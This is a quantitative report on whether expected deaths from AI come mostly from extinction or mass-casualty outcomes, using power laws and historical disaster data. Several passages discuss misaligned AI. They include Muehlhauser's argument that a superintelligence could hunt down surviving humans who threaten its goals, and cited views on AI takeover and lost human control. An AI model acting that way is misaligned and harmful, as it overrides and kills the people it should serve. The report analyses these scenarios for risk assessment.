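# Are expected deaths from AI dominated by the worst outcomes?

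## What does it mean for the worst outcomes to dominate expected deaths?

Artificial intelligence could cause disasters of very different sizes. Autonomous cars have already crashed, and some researchers fear that future systems could kill everyone. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the possible causes into three groups. People may use AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen. AI systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend, which is called misalignment. The spread of AI through economies and institutions may also cause harm that no one intended. The cause alone does not determine the death toll. An engineered pathogen, for example, might kill a hundred people or a large part of humanity.

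Risk analysts compare a likely small disaster with an unlikely huge one by multiplying each death toll by its probability. Expected deaths are the sum of these products over all possible outcomes. Safety engineers use this measure routinely. *Risk Metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls it "potential loss of life" and defines it as the expected number of fatalities per year in a given population. The worst outcomes dominate expected deaths if they contribute more than half of the sum, however improbable they are.

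The count of expected deaths includes only people who are alive when the disaster happens, not the generations who would never be born after an extinction. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made a crude estimate that the destruction of the Earth would prevent 10^17 lives, assuming 10 billion people at a time, lifespans of a hundred years and a billion more years of life on Earth. That is some ten million times the present population, so including those lives would make extinction dominate at almost any probability worth discussing. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes the aim of minimising expected deaths from the aim of protecting humanity's long-term potential. Under the first aim, the answer depends much more on the actual probabilities.

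### A worked example

A severity distribution gives the probability of each possible death toll. Nobody knows the true distribution for AI. The made-up example below assumes a world of 8 billion people and three possible disasters, at most one of which happens.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 44.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Small disaster | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 0.006% |
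| Large disaster | 5% | 10 million | 500,000 | 5.9% |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8,000,000 | 94.1% |
| All outcomes | 100% | | 8,500,500 | 100% |

About 94% of the expected deaths come from extinction, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Extinction is 50 times less likely than the large disaster, but it would kill 800 times as many people, so it contributes 16 times as much to the total.

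The worst outcomes don't always dominate expected deaths. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, describes a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has an annual probability of 1 in 100; the other kills 100 and has an annual probability of 1 in 1,000. Neither dominates, because the larger accident is ten times as deadly but a tenth as likely, so each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year. For real hazards, whether the worst outcomes dominate depends on how fast probability falls as the death toll rises. Some hazards follow a power law, and for these the fall can be slow.

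Engineers usually draw the distribution as an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the death toll reaches or passes each size. In the example the curve stands at 55.1% for any toll up to 1,000, drops to 5.1% for tolls between 1,000 and 10 million, and then to 0.1% all the way up to 8 billion. The area under the curve equals the expected deaths. One can see why by taking the deaths one at a time: the first death happens with probability 55.1%, so does the thousandth, the millionth happens with probability 5.1%, and adding up these probabilities for every possible death gives the total:

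551 + 509,949 + 7,990,000 = 8,500,500

The three terms are the areas under the three steps. They differ slightly from the rows of the table because an extinction also includes a first death and a millionth death.

The curve can be misleading, though. According to the TU Delft chapter, analysts often plot it with logarithmic scales on both axes so that very different scenarios fit on one page. The range from 10 million to 8 billion deaths then takes up less than a third of the horizontal axis. On an ordinary scale, that range takes up more than 99% of the axis and contains almost all of the area under the curve.

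### The likeliest toll, the median and the expectation

In the example, the most likely death toll and the median, the figure that splits the probability in half, are both 1,000. The expected toll is 8.5 million, which doesn't match any of the possible outcomes.

A small change in the probabilities makes the most likely, median and expected tolls all different. If the probability of the small disaster falls from 50% to 46%, the chance of no disaster rises to 48.9%. The most likely toll is then zero, the median is still 1,000, and the expected toll has fallen by 40. Someone betting on the exact number of deaths should care about the most likely toll, and someone who wants a number that the toll is about equally likely to be above or below should care about the median. Neither can be used to work out how many lives a reduction in risk would save on average. So a forecaster can consistently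 think that AI will probably kill few people or none and also put the expected toll in the millions.

Dividing the expected deaths by the population gives the average person's chance of dying in one of these disasters, which here is about 0.106%, or one in 940. Extinction accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that.

Not everyone accepts multiplying a small probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. Kent considered a hypothetical accident at a particle collider in the United States, in which the experiment would create a form of matter that consumed the Earth. One group of physicists had argued from astronomical evidence that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and regarded this as ample reassurance. Kent multiplied that limit by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel at the European laboratory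 CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the global population. Kent replied that clearly nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and argued that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad.

The second half of that answer needs an assumption about attitudes to risk that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Someone can accept 120 as the correct expectation and still deny that a remote chance of losing everyone deserves the same response as 120 certain deaths. Kent also stressed that the physicists had found an upper limit and had not estimated the risk, which may well be zero. The figure of 120 expected deaths is therefore also an upper limit.

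### The wide claim and the narrow claim

Here, "the worst outcomes", or the extreme tail, are those that kill more than 10% of humanity, which is 800 million people. They include extinction. A mid-scale disaster kills at least 50 people and at most 10% of humanity. Both thresholds come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. Its questions covered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and catastrophes in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. An event that does $100 billion in damage but kills nobody doesn't add to expected deaths. Grey and Segerie use the 10% figure differently. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and their examples include mass unemployment,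 which need not kill anyone.

Given these boundaries, the claim that the worst outcomes dominate expected deaths can mean two things. The wide claim is that most expected deaths come from the extreme tail. The narrow claim is that most come from extinction alone. The narrow claim implies the wide one, since extinction is part of the extreme tail, but the wide claim does not imply the narrow one. Suppose the 0.1% chance of extinction in the worked example were instead a 0.02% chance that everyone dies and a 0.08% chance that half of humanity does. Extinction would then contribute 1.6 million expected deaths and the other outcome 3.2 million, out of a total of 5.3 million. The extreme tail would still account for about 91% of expected deaths, but extinction for only about 30%.

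So the narrow claim depends on how likely extinction is compared with disasters that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave survivors. A disaster that kills just over 10% of humanity causes about a tenth as many deaths as extinction, so it has to be nearly ten times as likely to add as much to expected deaths. Beckstead, writing for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, thought that extinction was much less likely than a lesser global catastrophe for every global risk he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI. If he is right, the narrow claim looks doubtful for pandemics and nuclear war. The wide claim would not follow for them either, because his lesser catastrophes start at "hundreds of millions" of deaths, and some of those would fall below the 10% line.

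The exception for AI is contested. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people in stocked bunkers could outlast most catastrophes, whereas a machine much more intelligent than humans could seek out the survivors who threatened its goals. On that view, an AI disaster that killed billions would be more likely than other catastrophes of that size to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone who was left, because human populations are dispersed and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Muehlhauser suggests a possible mechanism but does not show how probable it is.

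Writers on other hazards have made both claims, as well as weaker ones. The abstract of *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* makes a strong version of the wide claim about wars and earthquakes, that most of the expected harm lies in extreme events that kill most people on Earth. Such events are well above the 10% threshold, but this leaves the narrow claim open. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an analysis of war deaths, found that 98.8% of annual conflict deaths, measured as a share of world population, fell in years when conflict killed at least 0.01% of humanity. Its median estimate of the annual probability that a conflict causes extinction was zero. Deaths were heavily concentrated in the more severe years, but 0.01% of today's population is 800,000 people, a thousandth of the minimum for the extreme tail. A finding that the biggest events cause most of the deaths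 therefore supports neither claim unless we know how many people those events kill.

### Loss of control is not the same as death

Much of the debate about AI concerns terrible, permanent outcomes that may not be fatal. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacities it needs for a viable civilisation, although people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, although they may remain numerous and prosperous. The three can overlap, and any of them can count as an "existential catastrophe". Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that mortality alone cannot measure the severity of such a catastrophe.

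The probability of an existential catastrophe does not determine how many people would die in one, and public estimates often combine outcomes that kill everyone with outcomes that might not. AI researchers often give a number called p(doom). Some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. A much-cited survey by the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers, in a single question, for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. At 5%, the expected toll would be 400 million of the world's 8 billion people if every one of those outcomes killed everyone, and lower if some left survivors.

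The conversion takes one more quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki write the expected loss from an event E as

E[L] = P(E) · E[L | E]

where P(E) is the probability of the event and E[L | E] is the average loss if it happens. With deaths as the loss, the second factor is the average number of people who die in an existential catastrophe. Take an invented forecaster who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 10%: 3% for extinction, 3% for a collapse that kills half of humanity, and 4% for a disempowerment in which nobody dies. The average toll, given a catastrophe, is 3.6 billion, and the expected deaths come to 360 million. Multiplying 10% by the whole population would have given 800 million. Deaths in disasters outside E, such as a cyberattack that kills thousands, have to be added separately.

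The average death toll is enough to calculate the total, but not to tell whether the wide or the narrow claim is true. Extinction accounts for two thirds of this forecaster's 360 million expected deaths. A second forecaster who expected every existential catastrophe to kill exactly 45% of humanity would get the same total, but none of those deaths would come from extinction.

People who work on the problem often treat the step from lost control to mass death as a separate question. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, but says only that "most people could die" afterward. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that, on typical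 worldviews, whether a takeover by misaligned AI would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation should not change one's actions much, and points out that the survivors would be disempowered in either case. In a count of expected deaths, however, going from 25% to 90% multiplies the contribution of takeover by 3.6.

### What turns on the answer

How expected deaths are distributed across outcomes helps determine whether averting the worst case or averting many smaller disasters would save more lives in expectation. In the worked example, eliminating the risk of the 10-million-death disaster would save 500,000 lives in expectation, as would cutting the probability of extinction by one sixteenth, from 0.1% to 0.09375%. Eliminating the risk of the small disaster, by far the most likely of the three, would save 500.

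These figures don't account for what each reduction would cost or whether anyone knows how to achieve it. Safeguards against a familiar kind of accident may work reliably, while an attempt to cut the risk of extinction by a sixteenth may do nothing. Beckstead mentions that it may also be easier to win support for work against the lesser catastrophes, because people generally see them as much more likely. Some precautions would reduce the risks in several rows of the table at once. A measure that stopped engineered pathogens from spreading would lower the chance of both an outbreak that kills thousands and one that kills billions, and its value in expected lives would be the sum of the two effects.

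## Which shapes of severity distribution put most expected deaths at the top?

The worked example allowed only three disasters, but a real hazard can kill any number of people. To describe how its probability falls as the toll rises, analysts often start from a power law:

P(D ≥ s) = k·s^(−α)

Here D is the death toll, s is a given size, and k is a constant that reflects how common the disasters are overall. The tail exponent α sets how fast the probability falls as the toll rises. Multiplying the toll by ten divides the probability by 10^α at every scale, whether from 100 deaths to 1,000 or from 10 million to 100 million. When α is small, the probability falls slowly and the tail is heavy.

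The economist Robin Hanson contrasts car accidents with supernovae in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. If car accidents followed a power law, they would have a high exponent, because most involve one or two cars and hardly any involve a hundred. Deaths from supernovae would probably have a low exponent, because a supernova that killed anyone on Earth would probably kill a great many.

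### The tail exponent

We can divide the possible death tolls into tenfold bands, such as 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. Events in each band are, on average, ten times as deadly as events in the band below, and 10^α times less likely. Each band therefore contributes 10/10^α, or 10^(1−α), times as many expected deaths as the one below.

Calculus gives the same answer. The probability density at a toll of s is α·k·s^(−α−1). Multiplying by s and integrating, the events that kill between a and b people contribute

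α·k/(1 − α) · (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α))

expected deaths, provided α is not exactly 1. Multiplying both a and b by ten multiplies this quantity by 10^(1−α).

Higher bands contribute more expected deaths than lower ones if the exponent α is below 1, and fewer if it is above 1. For example, the band from 100 million to 1 billion deaths is six bands above the band from 100 to 1,000. It contributes 1,000 times as many expected deaths as the lower band if α is 0.5, and a thousandth as many if α is 1.5. If α is exactly 1, all bands contribute equally.

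If α were at or below 1 and the toll had no upper limit, the expected toll would be infinite. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of the mathematics, explains that the average of any real record is still finite, but varies enormously from one record to the next and must occasionally be huge. The average toll of past disasters is then a poor guide to the expected toll of the next one. (The survey's exponents are higher by one than the α used here, because they describe the density and not the exceedance curve.)

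Death tolls cannot exceed the number of people alive. How the power law behaves near that limit determines whether the narrow claim, that most expected deaths come from extinction alone, can be true.

### A hard ceiling

The simplest assumption is that the power law describes the strength of an event, S, and that the event kills S people or the whole population T, whichever is smaller:

D = min(S, T)

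Hanson calls this a very hard cutoff. An event strong enough to kill 8 billion people kills everyone, and a stronger one can't kill more, so all the probability that the power law assigns to tolls above 8 billion becomes probability of extinction. (His paper prints "max", evidently a slip for "min", since "max" would make every small accident kill everyone.)

The share of expected deaths due to extinction follows in a few steps:

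- The probability of extinction is k·T^(−α). Multiplied by T deaths, it contributes k·T^(1−α).
- By the formula above, all smaller events together contribute about α/(1 − α) · k·T^(1−α). This leaves out a correction for the smallest tolls, which is negligible when α is well below 1.
- The two add up to k·T^(1−α)/(1 − α), so extinction's share of the total is 1 − α.

The same calculation gives the whole extreme tail's share of expected deaths. Events that kill less than a tenth of humanity contribute a fraction α·0.1^(1−α) of the total, so events that kill more contribute the remaining 1 − α·0.1^(1−α).

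Hanson quotes an exponent of 0.41 for deaths in both wars and earthquakes. With that value, extinction accounts for 59% of expected deaths and the extreme tail for about 90%, so both the narrow and the wide claims hold.

When α is close to or above 1, the smallest events matter, so the calculation needs a lower limit. The natural choice is 50 deaths, where mid-scale disasters begin. At α = 1, extinction contributes k expected deaths and everything between 50 deaths and 8 billion contributes k·ln(8 billion/50), or 18.9k. Extinction's share is therefore 1/19.9, or about 5%. The table gives the shares for four exponents, calculated from these formulas; Hanson does not give them.

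| Tail exponent α | Chance that an event killing at least 50 kills everyone | Share of expected deaths from extinction | Share from the extreme tail, extinction included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 in 2,300 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 550,000 | 30% | 65% |
| 1 | 1 in 160 million | 5% | 17% |
| 1.4 | 1 in 300 billion | 0.015% | 0.09% |

Under a hard ceiling, the narrow claim requires an exponent below 0.5, and the wide claim requires one below about 0.8. An exponent below 1 makes larger events contribute more to expected deaths than smaller ones, but this is not enough for either claim.

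The second column is a reason for caution. At α = 0.41, one in every 2,300 disasters that kill at least 50 people would end humanity. Nobody can check this figure against experience, because no recorded disaster comes near that size. Hanson warns that an exponent is only known to apply over the range of sizes in the data, and he treats the power law beyond that range as a reference case. He says we should worry less about hazards whose largest events are rarer than a power law implies, and more about those whose largest events are more common.

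Even a small chance of a low exponent can put most expected deaths in the extreme tail. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that α is 1.4 and gives a 1% chance to 0.41. Given a disaster that kills at least 50 people, the expected toll is about 175 under the first exponent and 5.9 million under the second. The weighted average is about 59,000, and more than 99% of it comes from the unlikely exponent, so the extreme tail's share is still about 89%. An analyst who rejects the wide claim because the exponent is high must therefore be very confident that it stays high up to the largest death tolls.

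### A soft ceiling

The hard ceiling assumes that people hardly differ in their ability to survive. Hanson also considers the opposite case, in which some people are much harder to kill than others, because of where they live, what they have stored, or their health, intelligence or military strength. He replaces the minimum with

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small events, 1/T is tiny compared with 1/S, so D is almost equal to S and the power law is unchanged. As the death toll nears the whole population, extra strength adds fewer and fewer deaths. An event with S equal to the whole population kills half of it. Killing 90% takes an event nine times as strong, killing 99% takes one 99 times as strong, and leaving only 100 survivors out of 8 billion takes one about 80 million times as strong.

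Hanson assumes that humanity could recover from as few as 100 people living close together. With his numbers for war, the hard ceiling implies roughly a one in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. The soft ceiling implies a one in 500,000 chance each year of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people.

The effect on expected deaths is just as large. Hanson writes that for hazards with low exponents, someone who cared only about the number of deaths would care most about events that kill roughly half of humanity. The formula supports this if event strengths are compared in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The largest contribution to expected deaths then comes from events that kill a fraction 1 − α of the population, or 59% when α is 0.41.

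The peak is broad. At α = 0.41, about 14% of expected deaths come from events that kill less than a tenth of humanity, 57% from events that kill between 10% and 90%, and 29% from events that kill more than 90%. Extinction, counted as fewer than 100 survivors, contributes about 0.04%. Hanson notes that if the survivors were scattered and could not reach each other, many thousands might be needed to avoid extinction. Even if a million were too few, extinction's share would be only about 2%.

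The wide claim therefore still holds after the change of ceiling, with the extreme tail still accounting for 86% of expected deaths, but the narrow claim fails completely. The two ceilings share the same exponent and differ only in what happens to the last survivors, so no one could tell them apart using a record of ordinary disasters.

The ceiling that fits AI depends on the kind of disaster. An engineered pathogen or a long power grid failure would be closer to the soft ceiling, because some people would survive by being remote, well supplied or lucky. Luke Muehlhauser argues that a superintelligent machine could seek out people in bunkers. Hiding or stockpiling would then make little difference, so his argument in effect supports the hard ceiling. The distinction affects policy because, as Hanson points out, refuges are worth building only where people's chances of survival vary. Where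 they don't, almost no event would leave humanity near the borderline between survival and extinction, and the only useful course is to prevent large disasters.

### Tails that bend downwards

Many skewed quantities do not follow a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of wildfires on federal land in the United States. Their sizes span six orders of magnitude, but their frequency could fall off exponentially at the largest sizes. If deaths from AI followed the same pattern, extrapolating a power law from the middle of the range would overestimate the probability of the most extreme outcomes.

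One common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. When both axes are logarithmic, its exceedance curve gets steadily steeper, so the effective exponent keeps rising with the toll. In practice the lognormal can behave like a thin-tailed or a fat-tailed distribution, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) heads a passage on it "The Lognormal is Neither Thin Nor Fat Tailed".

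For a hypothetical hazard with a median toll of 1,000 deaths, the extreme tail's share of expected deaths depends on how widely the tolls are spread. If about two thirds of events fall within a factor of 10 of the median, between 100 and 10,000 deaths, the extreme tail contributes only 0.016% of expected deaths. If two thirds fall within a factor of 100, between 10 and 100,000 deaths, it contributes 73%, including 31% from extinction, assuming a hard ceiling on the toll. Knowing the family of curves is therefore not enough to tell whether the worst outcomes dominate.

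The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible, and statisticians often use it for events above some threshold u:

P(D ≥ s) = (1 + ξ(s − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

This is the probability for an event that has already passed the threshold. The scale β is measured in deaths, and the shape parameter ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law at high death tolls, with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, the probability falls to zero at a finite death toll, and no larger toll is possible.

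The sign of ξ can determine whether the worst outcomes dominate expected deaths, and it can be very hard to infer from small events. Suppose u is 50 deaths and β is 1 million. With ξ = 2, the tail exponent is 0.5, and under a hard ceiling about half of expected deaths come from extinction and 85% from the extreme tail. With ξ = −0.1, no event can kill more than about 10 million people, and the extreme tail contributes nothing. Yet for any toll up to 100,000, the share of events that reach it differs by less than one percentage point between the two curves. At 100,000, the share is 91.3% under the first and 90.4% under the second. An analyst would need a very large number of disasters to tell the curves apart, unless some killed far more than 100,000 people.

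### A second hump

All of these curves describe a single population of events, in which a catastrophe is an ordinary accident that grew. Estimating the chance of large events from small ones depends on this assumption. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses this approach for insurance. One earlier dataset of cyber catastrophes contained only six events from the past decade, too few to fit any distribution. The paper therefore adds smaller attacks, nicknamed "cyber kittens", assuming that both kinds come from the same power-law distribution.

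The assumption fails if the largest disasters happen in a different way. The severity distribution may then have two humps, one made up of accidents and misuse on a familiar scale, and the other a separate chance of total loss. Let p be the probability of extinction, N the population and M the expected deaths from everything smaller. Extinction's share of expected deaths is

pN/(pN + M)

In the worked example, pN is 8 million and M is 500,500, so extinction's share of expected deaths is 94%, as in the table there. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the share would be 62%, and at one in 100,000 it would be 14%.

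This formula has no tail exponent. The record of small accidents helps estimate M but doesn't constrain p. A perfect fit to every AI incident so far, whether it had an exponent of 1.4 or a tail bending steeply down, would be equally compatible with a one in a thousand chance of extinction through some other route and with no chance at all. People who expect a second hump have to support their value of p with arguments about mechanisms, and their opponents can't refute that value by pointing out that past accidents were small.

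The narrow claim also requires the second hump to be at extinction itself. A hump centred on events that kill half of humanity could support only the wide claim.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that the toll from a superintelligence would be "sharply bimodal", with either few deaths or nearly everyone dead. Levin compares this to airliner crashes. Roughly half of fatal crashes kill everyone aboard, Levin says, and few kill an intermediate proportion, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers. Defences may also work until they fail altogether, as when an army protects civilians until its defeat exposes them to massacre.

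Levin assigns a 29% probability to extinction or something very close to it, 8% to a toll between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% to a toll below 1%. Even if every event in the lower two groups killed as many people as its group allows, the near-total outcomes would make up about three quarters of expected deaths. The airliner analogy explains how a gap in the middle could arise, but not how much of the probability belongs above it. Everyone in a crashing airliner undergoes the same impact, but under the soft ceiling, humanity as a whole would not.

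Physical systems sometimes produce separate humps. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, uses the term "dragon-kings" for events too large to fit the power law that smaller events follow. One of his examples is a piece of composite material under constant stress. Small cracks release bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law, and then the material breaks apart, releasing many times more energy than the largest earlier burst. The final rupture differs from the earlier bursts because by then the existing damage is causing further damage.

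Strong coupling between the parts of a system is a common cause of very large events that occur more often than a power law implies. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a simulation of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a surface. As the springs get stiffer the slips get larger, and with very stiff springs all the blocks slip at once far more often than the power law for smaller slips implies. An experiment on epileptic seizures in rats found a similar pattern. In nine rats given low doses of a convulsant drug, seizure sizes followed a power law. In 19 rats given the highest tolerable doses, there were very large seizures in addition to those that followed the power law.

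Such cases show that second humps exist, but they don't show that they are common. Sornette and Ouillon call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data on extreme events are scarce. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) adds that dragon-kings are hard to distinguish from ordinary large events. The difficulty is much worse for human extinction, because no one would survive to record a case.

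### Why AI might produce a heavy tail or a second hump

AI systems are becoming linked in ways that could make many of them fail together. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn insurers that losses from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could become heavy-tailed. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one company's model could spread quickly to every application built on it. Some attacks work on models from all the major developers. Interacting agents can also set off feedback loops, like those among trading algorithms that have caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

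Trout and colleagues also describe factors that work against this. Each company maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another supplier, and rapid updates remove many flaws before they accumulate. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many systems, but none had caused a major loss when the report appeared in July 2026. The report is mainly about financial losses. A failure that stopped half the world's AI agents might be extremely expensive but kill few people, so a heavy tail in insured losses doesn't imply one in deaths.

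*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a more abstract argument. It models an AI system whose condition is described by one number, such as its degree of misalignment. A control parameter, here called c because α already means the tail exponent, varies at random. It could be computing power, the system's capacity to act on its own, or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss while c is below a threshold c₀. If c rises above c₀, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state with a large loss.

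Mathematicians call such a change a bifurcation. According to *Prediction* (2010), they have proved that, under fairly general conditions, the behaviour of almost arbitrarily complex systems reduces to a few standard forms near a bifurcation. This gives Perrier some justification for modelling an AI system with a very simple equation. But the result applies only near the bifurcation, so it doesn't show how far the system will jump or how many people will die.

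Perrier concludes that the probability of an extreme loss is then essentially the probability of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a tail like a power law's. But his derivation combines two cases that should be separated because they work differently.

In the first case, the loss grows without limit as c approaches the threshold from above:

loss = A·(c − c₀)^(−q)

where A and q are positive constants. The loss exceeds s only if c lies within (A/s)^(1/q) of the threshold. If c is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that small interval, the probability is proportional to its width, and therefore to s^(−1/q). The result is a power law with α = 1/q, even though nothing about c was extreme. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes this mechanism in general terms, for any quantity that is an inverse power of another quantity that can come close to zero. With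 q = 2 the tail exponent is 0.5, low enough for extinction to make up half of expected deaths under a hard ceiling. With q = 0.5 it is 2, and small events dominate.

In this case, the worst losses happen when the system has barely crossed the threshold, and a system far beyond it does less harm. That might be true of some physical systems, but it is hard to see why an AI system with more computing power or autonomy would do less harm.

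In the second case, the loss starts small at the threshold and grows in proportion to (c − c₀)^q as c moves past it. Perrier's main example, a type of bifurcation called a fold, is of this kind. An extreme loss requires an extreme value of c. If the upper tail of c follows a power law with exponent a, the losses have a power-law tail with exponent a/q. If c has a thin tail, like that of a bell curve, the losses have no power-law tail either. Any heavy tail in the losses therefore comes from the distribution of c rather than from crossing the threshold, and predicting one requires a separate reason to expect extreme values of c.

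Perrier's conclusion about crossing probabilities fits a third possibility better than either of these. He allows that the loss might become very large but remain finite above the threshold. If every crossing led to roughly the same enormous loss, the probability of that loss would equal the probability that c exceeds c₀, and the severity distribution would have a second hump. If that loss is the death of everyone, its probability is the p in the formula for extinction's share.

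All three versions assume that the danger depends on a single parameter with a sharp threshold, that the parameter has a real chance of crossing it, and that the harm is great above the threshold and zero below it. Perrier calls this a toy model, doesn't test it on data, and says that what the parameter would represent is still open to debate. Applying the model to deaths also requires knowing how the number of people killed depends on the system's condition, and the model specifies only that this number rises with the severity of the condition.

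## What do wars, pandemics and other past disasters show?

Records of past disasters let analysts measure the tail exponent for some hazards. In 2007 Robin Hanson collected published estimates of it in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. The shares in the last two columns of the table were calculated for this report by applying the hard-ceiling formulas to the exponents he collected.

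| Hazard | Exponent α for deaths | Share of expected deaths from the extreme tail | Share from extinction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 95% | 74% |
| Wars, earthquakes | 0.41 | 90% | 59% |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 78% | 42% |
| Floods | 1.35 | 0.2% | 0.035% |
| Tornadoes, terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.09% | 0.015% |

Hanson concludes that the very largest events account for most expected deaths from wars, earthquakes, hurricanes and plagues. He warns that this projects the power law far beyond the data.

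The projection is hard to believe for some of these hazards, because an earthquake shakes only one region and most people who catch measles survive. Hanson suggests that large disasters may kill indirectly, by causing a social collapse. Earthquake energy has an exponent of about 1 but earthquake death tolls have an exponent of 0.41, so the biggest earthquakes kill more people than they would if deaths rose in proportion to energy. Collapse might explain the difference, though Hanson accepts that it might not. A collapse that began in one region would have to spread across the world to reach the extreme tail, and none of these exponents measures how likely that is.

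The exponents also depend on who estimates them and how. Analysts have used the same list of 118 wars between 1816 and 1980 to obtain an α of 0.4 with one method and 0.8 with another. Under a hard ceiling, extinction accounts for 60% of expected deaths if α is 0.4 and 20% if it is 0.8. At 0.8, the extreme tail as a whole accounts for almost exactly half. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports a value equivalent to 0.53 for the larger wars in a set of 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. The median war in that set killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

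For terrorism, the exponent of 1.4 is an average over several decades. Over shorter periods it has ranged from about 0.75 to 1.75, and at 0.75 the wide claim would hold. Extrapolating the long-run average gives roughly a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. That amounts to 24 expected deaths, far fewer than ordinary attacks cause.

### Correcting past averages for the ceiling

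In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tried to estimate the expected toll of a pandemic, accounting for both the heavy tail and the limit on how many people can die. They used 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. A power law fitted directly to such data implies an infinite expected toll, which is impossible.

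Their method has three steps. First, they replace each death toll Y with a number Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

H is the world population and L is the smallest toll that counts as an epidemic. The replacement hardly changes any toll recorded so far. With a population of 8 billion and a small L, it turns 10 million deaths into 10.006 million, but it turns 4 billion into 5.5 billion and the death of everyone into an infinite toll.

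Second, they fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of Z above 200,000, about 35% of the epidemics. The fit gives ξ = 1.62, equivalent to a tail exponent of 0.62, and a scale β of 1.17 million. Third, they convert the fitted curve back into real deaths and calculate its average, which is now finite because no toll can exceed H. They call this average a "shadow mean" because it includes large events that the record does not contain.

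The epidemics above the threshold killed 13.9 million people on average, but the shadow mean is 20.1 million. After adding the smaller epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb put the overall expected toll at 7 million instead of 4.9 million. When the tail is heavy, a past average tends to be too low because much of the expected toll comes from events so rare that a typical record has none.

The published correction may be too small. Putting the fitted ξ and β into the generalised Pareto formula gives an average of about 57 million above the threshold. Multiplying that by the 35% of epidemics that pass the threshold gives about 20 million. So the published shadow mean already seems to be an average over all epidemics, in which case it should be compared with 4.9 million.

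The same fit can be used to test the wide and narrow claims, though Cirillo and Taleb do not do so. About 72% of expected pandemic deaths come from the extreme tail, so the wide claim holds. The narrow claim fails, because only about 7% come from events that leave fewer than 100 survivors, Hanson's threshold for extinction. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation limits deaths less sharply than Hanson's hard ceiling but more sharply than his soft one. Under their transformation, killing all but 100 people takes an event about 18 times as strong as the one that would kill everyone under the hard ceiling. Under the soft ceiling, it takes an event 80 million times as strong as that one.

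These shares are very uncertain. To test whether errors in the historical figures mattered, Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and the fit still implied an apparently infinite mean. But the standard error of ξ is 0.52. Two standard errors either way give tail exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, so either the largest or the smallest pandemics could dominate.

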